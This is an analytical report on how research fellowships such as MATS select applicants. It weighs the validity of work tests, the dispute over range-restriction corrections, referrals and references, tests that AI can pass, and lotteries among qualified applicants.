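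Work tests appeal to programs that worry about false negatives because an applicant with no publications, from an unknown university, can still show that they can do the work. Tristan Hume, who leads part of a performance engineering team at Anthropic, designed a take-home test that more than 1,000 candidates have completed. He writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) that several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and that the test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them.

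### How well they predict performance

A 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, for many years the standard reference on hiring methods, ranked work samples highest. Sackett and several colleagues revised its figures in 2022. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets the original and revised figures side by side. Validity varies from one workplace to another, and about nine in ten workplaces should have a validity above the figure in the last column.

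| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Low end, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a guide. Structured interviews now have the highest average validity, but also one of the widest spreads, so a program that is unsure of its interviewers might reasonably prefer a work test.

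In a program with 2,000 applicants, 20% of them qualified, and 100 places, the drop in validity from 0.54 to 0.33 would reduce the number of qualified fellows from about 62 to about 43, according to the Taylor-Russell model. Choosing at random would give the program 20 on average.

Few programs rely on a single method, though. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of five common methods, not including work samples, and got 0.47 with the new figures and 0.51 with the old ones. Most of the loss in validity disappears when a program combines several kinds of evidence.

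The old figure for work samples came from a 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter that did not record which studies it had used. Roth and colleagues went back to the original research and excluded studies with obvious problems, such as testing only the best and worst workers, which inflates a correlation. In the remaining studies, work sample scores had an average correlation of 0.26 with job performance, or 0.33 after correcting for noise in the performance measures. The corrected figure is the same as the 2022 figure, so better data seem to explain most of the drop.

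They also looked at six results in which the person judging job performance had given the work test or knew the scores, and the average correlation was 0.69. MATS mentors often grade a work test and then rate the same person as a fellow. If MATS ever compares the two scores, it should expect the correlation to be inflated unless someone else grades the tests.

Only one of the usable results in Roth and colleagues' review came from job applicants, and the rest came from people who already had the job. Validity showed no clear trend from simple jobs to complex ones, which mildly supports applying the average to research. Adding a work sample to a general ability test raised validity by only about 0.06, partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other.

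Work tests may also be less fair than their reputation suggests. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, the average gap between Black and White test takers is 0.67 standard deviations on work samples, 0.79 on cognitive tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. Researchers used to think work tests produced smaller gaps between ethnic groups than cognitive tests. A work test can reward people who have had more chances to practice, even if it ignores where they studied.

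Work tests pose a further problem for programs that exist to train people. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples don't suit jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired. A fellowship can sensibly test for the skills it expects on the first day, but if it also tests for skills it plans to teach, it will reject people who would have learned them in a month.

### The argument over range restriction

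For most of the other methods, the new figures depend on a disputed estimate of range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when it is measured only among people already selected. Both sides agree that this happens, but they disagree about how much of it there was in the studies behind these averages.

Some studies test applicants and measure their performance later, but about 80% test current employees because it's quicker. Earlier reviewers usually worked out how much selection had narrowed the range of scores in the applicant studies, then applied the same correction to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues argue that this overcorrects, because employers hadn't normally used the test in question to hire their current staff, whose scores should therefore be nearly as varied as those of applicants.

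Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.25 with performance among current staff. If the staff's scores are 90% as spread out as applicants' scores, the simplest correction for this difference raises the correlation to 0.28. If they are only 70% as spread out, the corrected correlation is 0.35. Sackett and colleagues expect something like the first case in most studies of current staff, and recommend making no correction when the spread among applicants is unknown.

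Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, think the second case is typical of cognitive tests. They cite large older reviews in which both kinds of study gave about the same correlations, which would be surprising if range restriction affected one kind much more than the other. They say that not knowing the size of the problem is no reason to treat it as zero. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* adds that the range of employees' scores can also narrow after hiring, for instance when employers dismiss weak staff and promote strong ones.

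Sackett's side replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they support correction whenever the necessary data exist, but think reviewers usually don't have them.

The later evidence is mixed, but some of it favors the lower figures. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, analyzed 649 correlations between cognitive tests and performance and found that corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about 75% of cases. They think this is because employers increasingly require degrees, so the people applying for any one job are already similar. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* covers 153 samples from this century and puts the validity of cognitive tests at 0.22 after corrections. Fine (2025) found no significant difference when two financial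 institutions used the same assessment on existing and new consumers, though neither group was applying for a job.

The critics have changed their argument somewhat. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) objected to the ranking itself. Some figures in the ranking are corrected for range restriction and others aren't, so a gap between two methods may reflect the correction and not the methods. The paper also objected to comparing interviews, which are a method of assessment, with cognitive ability, which is a trait that interviews can measure. *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new correction and tested it on simulated data. In August 2025, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues) replied that most of the objections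 from Bobko and colleagues had nothing to do with the rule about when to correct.

Bobko's point about the ranking seems right, so the difference between 0.42 and 0.33 is not a reason to choose a structured interview over a work test. His point doesn't justify returning to the old estimate of 0.54 for work samples, which fell for other reasons.

Fellowships are also an unusual case. Even Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction is serious when an employer takes a tenth of applicants or fewer and selects them on something that correlates above 0.70 with the test being studied. MATS makes offers to about 6% of applicants. The usual corrections also don't directly apply, as Oh and colleagues note, when applicants must clear several hurdles in turn, which is how most fellowships select.

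### MATS's coding test

MATS used the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal, for three cohorts. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings.

| Cohort | Applicants with scores | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
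| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

MATS calls this a paradox and treats it as strong evidence against scoring applicants on the test. The pooled correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.05).

The fellows' coding scores probably varied almost as much as the applicants', since the AUCs suggest that the test correlated only moderately with selectors' overall judgment, perhaps at 0.35 to 0.55. Compensatory selection distorts the results more, because weaker coders needed other strengths to get in. If selectors' overall judgment had a correlation of 0.45 with coding scores and 0.50 with later ratings, a correlation of zero between scores and ratings among fellows would correspond to about 0.19 among all applicants. The pooled interval would become roughly 0 to 0.23. The test may therefore have been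 slightly useful, but these results provide little support for giving it much weight.

Mentors rated fellows separately on four qualities, and MATS describes the correlations between these ratings and coding scores as small and inconsistent. However, the correlations for commitment to the mission were all negative (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Learning to code seems unlikely to make people care less about AI safety, but compensatory selection could produce this pattern even if coding skill and commitment were unrelated among applicants.

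MATS counted anyone marked as having cheated as scoring zero. If most of those people were rejected, the AUCs for admission slightly overstate how well the test predicted admission.

MATS switched to a custom coding test for summer 2026. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that, among 676 applicants who had reached mentors and had a test score, the score had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting which applicants were ranked. Adding the test to the composite score raised its AUC by only 0.01.

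### The research exercise and the take-home

MATS also tested the research judgment of some summer 2026 applicants by asking them to assess a made-up research direction involving nanobots. This exercise is closer to a work test than the coding quiz is. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the exercise predicted whether a mentor ranked the applicant with an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69), about the same as the composite's AUC for the same 393 people.

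| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 46 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 35 | 12% |
| Marked as cheated | 24 | 64 | 12% |

The exercise was almost uncorrelated with the composite (0.03), so it measured something the composite didn't. Using both raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, although the gain could be due to chance.

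Applicants took the exercise only if they applied to streams that used it, and those who took it had higher composite scores than those who didn't. MATS says this makes the AUC too high. It's not obvious why, because the calculation leaves out everyone who didn't take the exercise, and comparing people within a stronger group normally makes a score look less predictive. The effect is probably small in any case. If the exercise and the composite are also nearly unrelated in the whole pool, selecting people with higher composite scores barely narrows the range of exercise scores.

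A more basic limitation is that mentors seem to have known the results when they made their rankings. If they trusted the exercise, they would have ranked high scorers more often whether or not it was a good test. Only the cohort's later ratings could show whether the exercise identified good applicants.

The third test is a five-hour research engineering task for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. They designed it without reference to MATS's scoring, which makes it a useful outside check. Among the 87 people who finished it, results had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with the coding test. MATS gives intervals of −0.17 to 0.26 for the composite and −0.08 to 0.36 for the coding test.

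Ordinary range restriction weakens this result the most, because these 87 people had already passed the composite cutoff and then the stream's own review. If their composite scores were half as spread out as those of all applicants, the upper limit of 0.26 would be about 0.48 in the full pool. Either a useless composite or a fairly good one could have produced this result. The result also compares one assessment with another, so it doesn't directly measure who does good research.

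The take-home results show how much streams differ. The stream rejected 80 people after grading the test, but mentors ranked 29% of them, presumably in other streams. A program that required every applicant to pass this test would have lost about 23 people whom some mentor wanted.

### Tests that AI can pass

The most worrying row in the research exercise table is the last, which covers the 24 of 393 people (6%) whom MATS marked as having misused AI. Their average score was as high as that of people with the top grade. MATS says streams disregarded those scores, and they mostly did, though mentors still ranked three of the 24.

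That only helps with the applicants MATS caught using AI. If another 24 used it undetected, they could make up as much as 44% of the applicants with the top grade, and each would look better than an honest applicant who only met expectations. Stricter detection would also flag some honest applicants, as it does with essays.

Hume ran into the same problem with a test that allowed candidates to use AI. This was an exception, since Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells applicants to do take-homes without Claude unless the company says otherwise. Candidates had to speed up a program running on a simulated chip. The first version, from early 2024, gave them four hours, on the theory that AI would struggle with a longer problem.

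By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole test to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the time limit. Hume restarted the test from the point where that model began to struggle and cut the time to two hours. This worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing mark in under an hour. By the end of the second hour, it had matched the best human score, which was set by someone who had also used AI heavily.

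Colleagues suggested banning AI, but that would have been hard to enforce, and Hume wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. Another suggestion was to pass only people who clearly beat Claude working alone. But people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, and by then Claude is well ahead of them, so a candidate's best strategy might have been to let Claude work and just watch.

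Hume next tried a tricky problem from real work at Anthropic. Claude solved that too, probably because engineers have written about similar problems for years. A set of odd puzzles finally worked. They use a tiny set of instructions, unlike anything most engineers do, and Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle.

Work tests are supposed to predict performance because they resemble the job, but the tasks that most resemble the job are also the ones that appear most often in AI training data. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have," Hume writes. The new puzzles resemble the job less and are closer to a general ability test, so using them has to be justified by evidence that they predict performance.

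The results so far are limited. Hume says early scores match the quality of candidates' past work, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the scores predict future work. The account gives no figures comparing hires with high and low scores. Stronger models have come out since, so the puzzles may no longer work as tests.

The studies behind the 0.33 validity for work samples date from long before AI could do the tasks, so they don't show how well such tests work now. A test with AI allowed could have a higher validity, since using AI well is a large part of the job. But it may also be that everyone's answers converge on whatever the best model produces, and the scores mostly reflect who paid for it.

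Instead of inventing stranger puzzles, a program can ask applicants to explain their work afterward. Someone who let AI choose an experiment may have trouble saying why it was better than the alternatives. But a live conversation with every applicant takes up mentors' time, which take-home tests were meant to save.

### How many people should take the test?

Hume's test went from four hours to two, partly because finding a free four-hour block was adding weeks to the hiring process, while two hours fits into a weekend. Candidates had liked the longer test because getting stuck on one bug was less likely to make them fail.

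Fellowship applicants may face several such tests. Some MATS mentors add their own, including the ten-hour task Kidd mentioned, to the standard ones. People with a demanding job, children or another offer are the most likely to give up, and some of them are the experienced applicants a program would want. MATS's records don't give a clear dropout rate. The five-hour take-home went to between 80 and 112 people, so perhaps a fifth never finished.

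Dropouts do little harm if they are a random sample of applicants. Suppose a program admits 5% of its applicants, and a fifth of the pool leaves rather than take a test. The average quality of its fellows falls by about 5%, and a rise in validity from 0.40 to 0.42 would offset this. The harm is greater if the best applicants are the most likely to leave.

A hypothetical program with 2,000 applicants and 100 places could give a two-hour work test to everyone, or only to the 400 who do best on the application form. Either way, readers spend three minutes on each form, and grading a test takes 15 minutes. The form has a validity of 0.30, the test has a validity of 0.33, and their errors are unrelated. The program selects on both scores combined if everyone takes the test, and on the test score alone if only 400 do.

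| | Test all 2,000 | Test 400 after a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' time on the test | 4,000 hours | 800 hours |
| Applicants' time per place | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| Reading forms | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Grading tests | 500 hours | 100 hours |
| Fellows' average quality, in standard deviations above the pool | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With no test, the figure would be 0.62. Testing 400 people therefore gets nearly three quarters of the possible improvement for a fifth of the testing hours. Testing the other 1,600 takes another 400 hours of grading and 3,200 hours of applicants' time, almost all of it spent by people who won't get in.

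The program could probably make better use of those 400 hours by improving the test or having more people grade each answer. If that raised validity from 0.33 to about 0.39, the program would do as well as if it tested everyone. Making the test longer is a less obvious improvement, because a ten-hour task for 400 people takes as much of applicants' time as a two-hour task for 2,000.

These results depend on the screen's validity. If the form had no validity, testing 400 people would produce fellows only 0.42 standard deviations above the pool, while choosing on the test alone from all 2,000 would produce 0.68. If 400 of the 2,000 applicants are qualified, even a screen with a validity of 0.30 removes about 268 of them before anyone sees their work. Most would have missed out anyway, since there are only 100 places, but the screen is hardest on people whose ability doesn't show on a form,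 the people a work test was supposed to help.

Automatic grading saves staff time but not applicants' time. A coding quiz marked by a computer takes no staff time however many people sit it, so programs may be tempted to send it to everyone. Applicants would still spend the 4,000 hours, which don't appear in the program's budget.

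## Referrals and references

A program can also ask someone who has worked with the applicant about things that a form or a two-hour test doesn't show. A *referral* brings someone into the pool, as when a current fellow persuades a friend to apply. A *reference* vouches for someone who is already applying. An *insider filter* rejects all applicants who have nobody in the field to vouch for them. A staff member who refers a friend usually vouches for them too, so most hiring research on referrals measures the effects of referring and vouching together.

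A referral on its own can't lower the miss rate, because the rate counts only people who apply. It may improve the cohort by bringing in a good researcher who wouldn't otherwise have applied, but more qualified people then compete for the same places. A reference can prevent error misses if it contains information the selectors don't already have. Rejecting all applicants without inside connections saves reading time, but it excludes every qualified outsider.

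A referrer who knows the applicant may have seen them drop a bad idea or finish a tedious experiment. If the referrer also knows the mentor, they can judge whether the two would work well together. Referrers who expect to recommend people again have a reason to be honest, because a bad recommendation would damage their reputation, but they may also just want to help a friend.

### Are referred workers better?

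Burks and colleagues (2015) compared referred and other workers at nine large US call-center, trucking and high-tech firms. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, although their measured skills were similar to other applicants'. Once hired, they were about as productive as other hires on most measures and much less likely to quit. Referred truckers had fewer accidents, and referred high-tech workers produced more patents, which is the result closest to research. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, cite the study as evidence that referrals raise the hiring rate and reduce turnover.

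Such productivity comparisons cover only people the firms chose to hire. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, avoided this problem in three experiments on an online job market. They hired workers, asked them to refer others, and then hired everyone who applied, with or without a referral. J-PAL's summary, *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, gives the sample as 1,266 people, including the referrers.

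Pallais and Sands found that referred workers performed better and were more likely to keep working, and that their profiles didn't fully explain the difference. There was no sign that they worked harder to protect the referrer's standing or the friendship, so the referrals contained information about ability that an employer would otherwise have missed. Referred workers did especially well when they worked directly with the person who referred them, so part of the benefit may depend on who works with whom. A fellow might excel under a mentor who has taught them before but be only average in another stream.

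Referral programs can also help an employer without improving its hiring choices. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programs in randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain. The programs reduced staff turnover by 15%, partly because referred employees stayed longer but mainly because other employees did. Friebel and colleagues think the most likely reason is that workers valued being involved in hiring. A manager who saw only the drop in turnover might have concluded that the stores had become better at choosing employees.

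Larger bonuses at the grocery chain brought in more referrals, but of lower quality. A fellowship that paid its alumni for each applicant they referred might therefore get more applications but few additional strong applicants.

### A stake in the result

*Who Gets the Job Referral?* (Beaman and Magruder, 2012) uses a simple model to explain when people refer the best candidate they know. Suppose an employee can refer either a friend who seems able or a less able cousin who needs the money. The employer pays the employee a bonus P if the person referred turns out to be able. The employee judges ability correctly with probability β. Helping the cousin is worth an extra d to the employee.

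The friend earns the employee the bonus with probability β, and the cousin with probability 1 − β. Choosing the friend therefore raises the expected bonus by (2β − 1)P, and the employee will do so if

P > d / (2β − 1)

If helping the cousin is worth $40, an employee who judges ability correctly 90% of the time needs a bonus of more than $50. One who is right 60% of the time needs more than $200, and no bonus will change the choice of someone who is guessing. A fixed fee for any referral won't change the choice either, because the employee also gets it for referring the cousin.

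Beaman and Magruder ran a referral experiment in Kolkata in 2009. They paid 561 men somewhat more than a typical day's income to solve four pattern puzzles, then offered each man money to bring back a male friend or relative "who would be good at the task you just completed". Some would get a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others would get 60 rupees plus up to 20 or 50 more, depending on how well the man they brought did.

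About 72% of the men brought someone. Before the newcomers started, the researchers told each referrer and his newcomer that the referrer would get the full bonus however the newcomer performed. The bonus could therefore affect whom a man chose, but it gave him no reason to pay the newcomer to try harder.

Men offered the larger bonus were about 8 percentage points more likely than those on fixed fees to bring a coworker and 7 points less likely to bring a relative. On average, they didn't bring better puzzle solvers. The larger bonus led only men who were good at the puzzles themselves to bring better solvers. Among men offered it, one who had scored one standard deviation higher brought someone who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher, while among those on fixed fees the difference was close to zero.

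The stronger puzzle solvers could also partly predict how their referrals would do, while the weaker ones predicted no better than chance. The pattern held when Beaman and Magruder controlled for the referrals' age, education, occupation and reasoning scores, so the stronger solvers seem to have known something that a résumé wouldn't show. The weaker men may also have known fewer people who were good at puzzles.

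Solving puzzles for an afternoon is very different from doing research. The men also had no ongoing relationship with the employer, so money was their only reason to choose carefully. A researcher who recommends students to the same program every year has a reputation to protect, which could have the same effect as a bonus. Programs could reasonably give more weight to references from people who are good at the work and whose earlier recommendations they can check.

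### Letters for economics doctorates

In academic admissions, people who write many references are often well known. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD program from 2013 to 2019 in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*. Each applicant had at least three referees, who wrote letters and rated the applicant on a standard form. The researchers then looked up which applicants went on to attend any top-ten program, and found that about 21% did.

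References were more closely linked to admission than test scores were. In the researchers' model, an applicant with average test scores and average references had about a 13% chance of admission. That rose to 25% if only the test scores were one standard deviation higher, and to 32% if only the references were one standard deviation better. References had this stronger link even though referees were generous, with more than half of their ratings putting the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group.

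Most referees wrote only one letter over the seven years. The 7% of referees who wrote at least five supplied 31% of the letters. More than half of this group were in the top 10% of a widely used ranking of economists, compared with 12% of those who wrote one letter. The table shows the share of applicants who attended a top-ten program, by how many of their three referees had written two or more letters.

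| Referees with two or more letters | US women | US men | Non-US women | Non-US men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 15% | 16% | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 38% | 45% | 22% | 25% |

Stronger students get letters from repeat letter writers, which explains part of the difference. Applicants with three such referees had test scores about 0.8 standard deviations higher than those with none. But a large gap remains among applicants with similar scores and references. An applicant who was average on both had about a 4% chance with no repeat letter writers and 16% with three. The analysis did not include undergraduate grades, which the committees could see, so grades may explain some of the remaining gap.

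Bai and colleagues argue that repeat writers distinguish better between applicants, so committees are right to trust them more. Repeat writers' ratings did rise more steeply with test scores, but the correlation between ratings and test scores was only about 0.2 for both kinds of referee. The steeper rise is therefore weak evidence that repeat writers are better judges.

Of the 2,456 people who applied from 2013 to 2015, 52 became assistant professors in a top-ten department. Applicants with two or three repeat letter writers were more likely to be among them, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for where people did their PhD. These results don't show whether the well-known referees recognized talent or helped people get into programs that then helped their careers.

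Bai and colleagues couldn't rule out that committees used the information efficiently and fairly. They also pointed out that well-known economists can write only a limited number of letters, which puts applicants who don't know one at a disadvantage. An alignment fellowship has a similar problem if its mentors recognize only a few names in a small field.

### References at MATS

MATS found that, among reference types, a reference from someone at an AI safety organization was most strongly linked to whether mentors ranked an applicant. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* uses mentors' ratings of 86 fellows from winter 2026 to check whether fellows with such references also did better work. The table leaves out groups of five or fewer.

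| Where a referee worked | Fellows with one | Their average rating | Average for other fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia, other science and engineering | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| AI safety organization | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| Academia, social science, humanities or policy | 10 | 7.44 | 7.44 |
| AI industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| Academia, AI and machine learning | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 |

Fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization had slightly higher ratings. If ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Fellows with an AI academic as a referee had lower ratings, and that gap is larger, but with so many categories, one could show a large gap by chance. Compensatory selection may also contribute, if a professor's reference helped people get in.

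Among the 59 fellows with complete data, having an AI safety reference explained none of the variance in ratings beyond what the human reviewers' scores explained. The reviewers had scored motivation for AI safety, among other things, so their scores probably already reflected most of what they could have learned from the reference.

This test covered only where referees worked, not what they wrote. A detailed letter from an unknown engineer could be much more informative than a vague one from a famous laboratory.

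MATS nevertheless recommends pointing out AI safety references to the mentors who make the final choices, because this is easy and the references are strongly linked with rankings. That link reflects what mentors already like. Mentors who see the same information in both the reviewers' scores and a separate label may give it too much weight. The label might add more to the AI grades that replaced the human scores in summer 2026, but MATS hasn't been able to test this yet.

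### Equal ability, unequal access

References help selectors notice good applicants with a suitable referee whom they would otherwise overlook. But they can make things worse for applicants without one, even if all the references are honest.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places. Half are insiders, who have worked with someone the program trusts, and half are outsiders. The two groups are equally able, with 200 qualified people in each. The application alone has a validity of 0.50, and a trusted reference raises it to 0.60. The program admits the people with the highest expected quality, given the evidence it has.

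| Rule | Places for insiders | Places for outsiders | Qualified fellows | Insiders' miss rate | Outsiders' miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore references | 50 | 50 | 58 | 85% | 85% |
| Use references where they exist | 65 | 35 | 64 | 79% | 89% |
| Admit only people with a trusted reference | 100 | 0 | 60 | 70% | 100% |
| Get equally good evidence on everyone | 50 | 50 | 68 | 83% | 83% |

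Using references improves the cohort and slightly reduces the overall miss rate, from 85% to 84%. But the number of qualified outsiders who get in falls from 29 to 21, even without favoritism. When selectors know little about an applicant, their best estimate stays close to the average, and only applicants with very high estimates get in. A glowing reference can raise an insider's estimate enough to get them in. A lukewarm one can lower it, but most of the insiders it hurts would have been rejected anyway.

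The insider filter also produces a slightly better cohort than ignoring references. A program that looked only at its fellows could think the filter was working well, even though the filter rejected all 200 qualified outsiders. If the references were worthless, the filter would produce only about 51 qualified fellows.

The groups may also differ in whom they recommend. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder studied this in Malawi in 2011, when a research organization was hiring people to carry out surveys. It advertised with flyers, tested the people who came and asked each of them to refer someone. When applicants could refer either sex, women made up only 30% of the people referred, compared with 38% of the applicants, and men referred other men 77% of the time.

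The men did know suitable women. When the organization told some of them to refer a woman, they found someone just as often as men told to refer a man, and the women they referred were just as likely to qualify. A bonus for good performance didn't lead men with a free choice to refer more women. Women with a free choice referred other women 43% of the time. But their referrals were, if anything, less likely to qualify, so they didn't make up for the men's choices.

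The people making referrals in Malawi were applicants, not employees, so they might have avoided naming strong rivals. Beaman and colleagues found no evidence of this when they made the competition more obvious, though their estimates were imprecise. Some people have nobody to refer them. *The Formation of Job Referral Networks*, a study of a town in northern Ethiopia, found that many residents had no access to local job contacts. *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) lists harm to underrepresented minorities and nepotism among the possible drawbacks of hiring through referrals.

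### An extra way in

Defenders of referrals can reply that a program doesn't have to use them as a filter. It can keep the ordinary route open and use recommendations to advance people whom that route would reject. MATS did this in summer 2026 when it let one mentor's trainees past its composite cutoff.

Recommendations work best if they earn an applicant another reading instead of extra points. Mentors would need about eight hours in total to read 50 recommended applications from below the cutoff, at ten minutes each. If the program also sent mentors a random sample of unrecommended applicants from below the cutoff, and mentors ranked applicants from both groups at the same rate, the recommendations would probably not be helping to find people the mentors wanted.

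When the total number of places is fixed, an extra route still takes places from other applicants. Outsiders do better if the program also collects stronger evidence about them, as in the last row of the table. Bai and colleagues describe how Colombia's government did this for students who couldn't attend a leading university, by introducing a national exam at the end of college. Attending an elite institution then mattered less in the job market. A fellowship could offer a work test or a short interview to promising applicants without a referee known to its mentors.

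It could also ask for different referrals. The men in Malawi found qualified women when asked to, so alumni who usually recommend people from their own laboratory might be able to name a strong candidate with no connection to AI safety.

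## Lotteries among qualified applicants

A program with more good applicants than places has to choose among people it can barely tell apart, even with tests and references. Some research funders and medical schools settle such cases by drawing lots.

### Four kinds of lottery

A *full lottery* gives everyone who meets the formal entry requirements the same chance. A *partial lottery* is a random draw among applicants who have passed a quality screen. In a *tie lottery*, the program admits its clear first choices, rejects clearly weaker applicants and draws lots among those too close to the cutoff to separate. A *weighted lottery* gives applicants with higher scores a better chance but doesn't guarantee them a place.

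The table applies each kind to the program in earlier examples, which has 2,000 applicants (400 of them qualified), 100 places and a validity of 0.50. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the pool's average.

| Method | Qualified fellows | Average quality | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the 100 highest scorers | 58 | 1.03 | 85% |
| Tie lottery: admit the top 50, draw 50 of the next 100 | 57 | 1.00 | 86% |
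| Weighted lottery: two-thirds chance for the top 100, one-third for the next 100 | 54 | 0.93 | 87% |
| Partial lottery: draw 100 of the top 200 | 51 | 0.88 | 87% |
| Full lottery | 20 | 0.00 | 95% |

Every lottery misses more qualified applicants than the ranking it replaces, though the tie lottery loses only one or two.

This would be true with other numbers too. Suppose that, given everything the program knows, one applicant has a 60% chance of being qualified and another has a 50% chance. Choosing the first for a single place is right 60% of the time, while tossing a coin is right 55% of the time. With more places, if gᵢ is the chance that applicant i is qualified and pᵢ is the chance that the program admits them, then

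expected number of qualified fellows = Σ pᵢgᵢ

The pᵢ have to add up to the number of places, so the total is highest when the program admits the people with the highest gᵢ. A lottery does equally well only if everyone in the draw is equally likely to be qualified. It does better than the program's own ranking only if that ranking is worse than chance, for instance because reviewers prefer safe proposals to good ones.

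In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) proved more generally that if a funder knows how scores and quality are related, some fixed choice does at least as well as any lottery. A lottery's expected result is an average over the selections it might produce, and at least one of those must be as good as the average.

### The argument for drawing lots

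The microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) should award grants by partial lottery. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers can recognize proposals that are infeasible or badly conceived.
2. Reviewers can't tell which of the remaining proposals will turn out best.
3. Ranking those proposals anyway takes a lot of time and money.
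4. Ranking also lets in bias. When only about a tenth of applications succeed, one hostile reviewer can sink a good one.
5. A draw is quick and treats everyone in it alike.

The NIH should use reviewers to identify the good proposals and then choose among them by lottery. If it could fund 10% of applications, the lottery might include the top 20% to 30%. Proposals that lost would enter another lottery four months later, and each researcher could enter only one proposal at a time.

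Reviewers of grants and conference papers agree much more about weak work than about strong work, but they will still disagree about who is above the bar for entering the lottery. A good applicant who falls just below the bar loses only a chance of a grant, so each of these mistakes does less harm than it would if everyone above the bar were funded. However, any weak proposal that gets past the bar has the same chance as the best one.

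The second premise is too strong. Fang and Casadevall rely partly on their reanalysis of NIH grants, in which review scores barely predicted productivity within the top 20%. They also cite an estimate that 59% of funded grants in one Australian program could have missed funding because of random variation in scores. But the NIH scores distinguished the top 2%, and range restriction made them look less accurate than they were. Fellowship selectors may do better. Among MATS fellows, human reviewers' scores correlated at about 0.35 with mentors' later ratings. If that estimate is right, a program shouldn't discard the scores.

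As for the third premise, the NIH's review center spent $110 million a year on about 75,000 applications, or roughly $1,500 each. That was only 0.4% of the agency's $30 billion budget, so cheaper reviewing wouldn't pay for many more grants. The time scientists spend seeking funding is worth more, and some estimate that it takes up at least half their working hours.

Ranking applicants less finely saves time, but drawing lots saves more only if reviewers can give a pass or fail instead of a score. A program that has already scored everyone to set its bar can admit the highest scorers without further work. In the example above, the partial lottery would have to save enough to fund about 14 more places to make up for the qualified fellows it loses.

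The fourth premise is plausible, but a draw removes bias only from the final choice. Fang and Casadevall cite a meta-analysis in which women were about 7% less likely than men to get a grant. If reviewers are just as biased when deciding who qualifies for the draw, women will be underrepresented in it too.

They also compare lotteries to index funds, which buy the whole market and often beat professional investors. The comparison is weak because share prices already reflect what many investors know, and grant proposals don't have prices.

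The argument supports a lottery among tied applicants better than one among the top 20% to 30%. It justifies randomizing between applicants whom reviewers can't tell apart, and reviewers can tell apart some of the people in that larger group.

### What a program gains from a draw

A lottery gives a chance to applicants whom a ranking would always reject. Suppose every fellowship's selectors slightly undervalue applicants from philosophy. If all the programs rank applicants, the same philosophers may narrowly miss out everywhere, whereas some of them will get in somewhere if the programs draw lots among everyone above a bar.

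A lottery also makes it possible to measure a program's effect. If 200 people pass the bar and 100 get places at random, the two groups should differ only by chance. Any later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the program compared with whatever the others did instead. This solves the main problem with studies of rejected grant applicants, which can't separate the effect of an award from the committee's good judgment. With 100 people in each group, the comparison would usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more.

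A program that ran a lottery would also learn whether its scores were useful. When a program admits people because of their scores, compensatory selection can make a good test look useless or even harmful. If it instead admits people at random from those above the bar, the correlation between scores and performance among those admitted is a fair estimate of the correlation for everyone above the bar.

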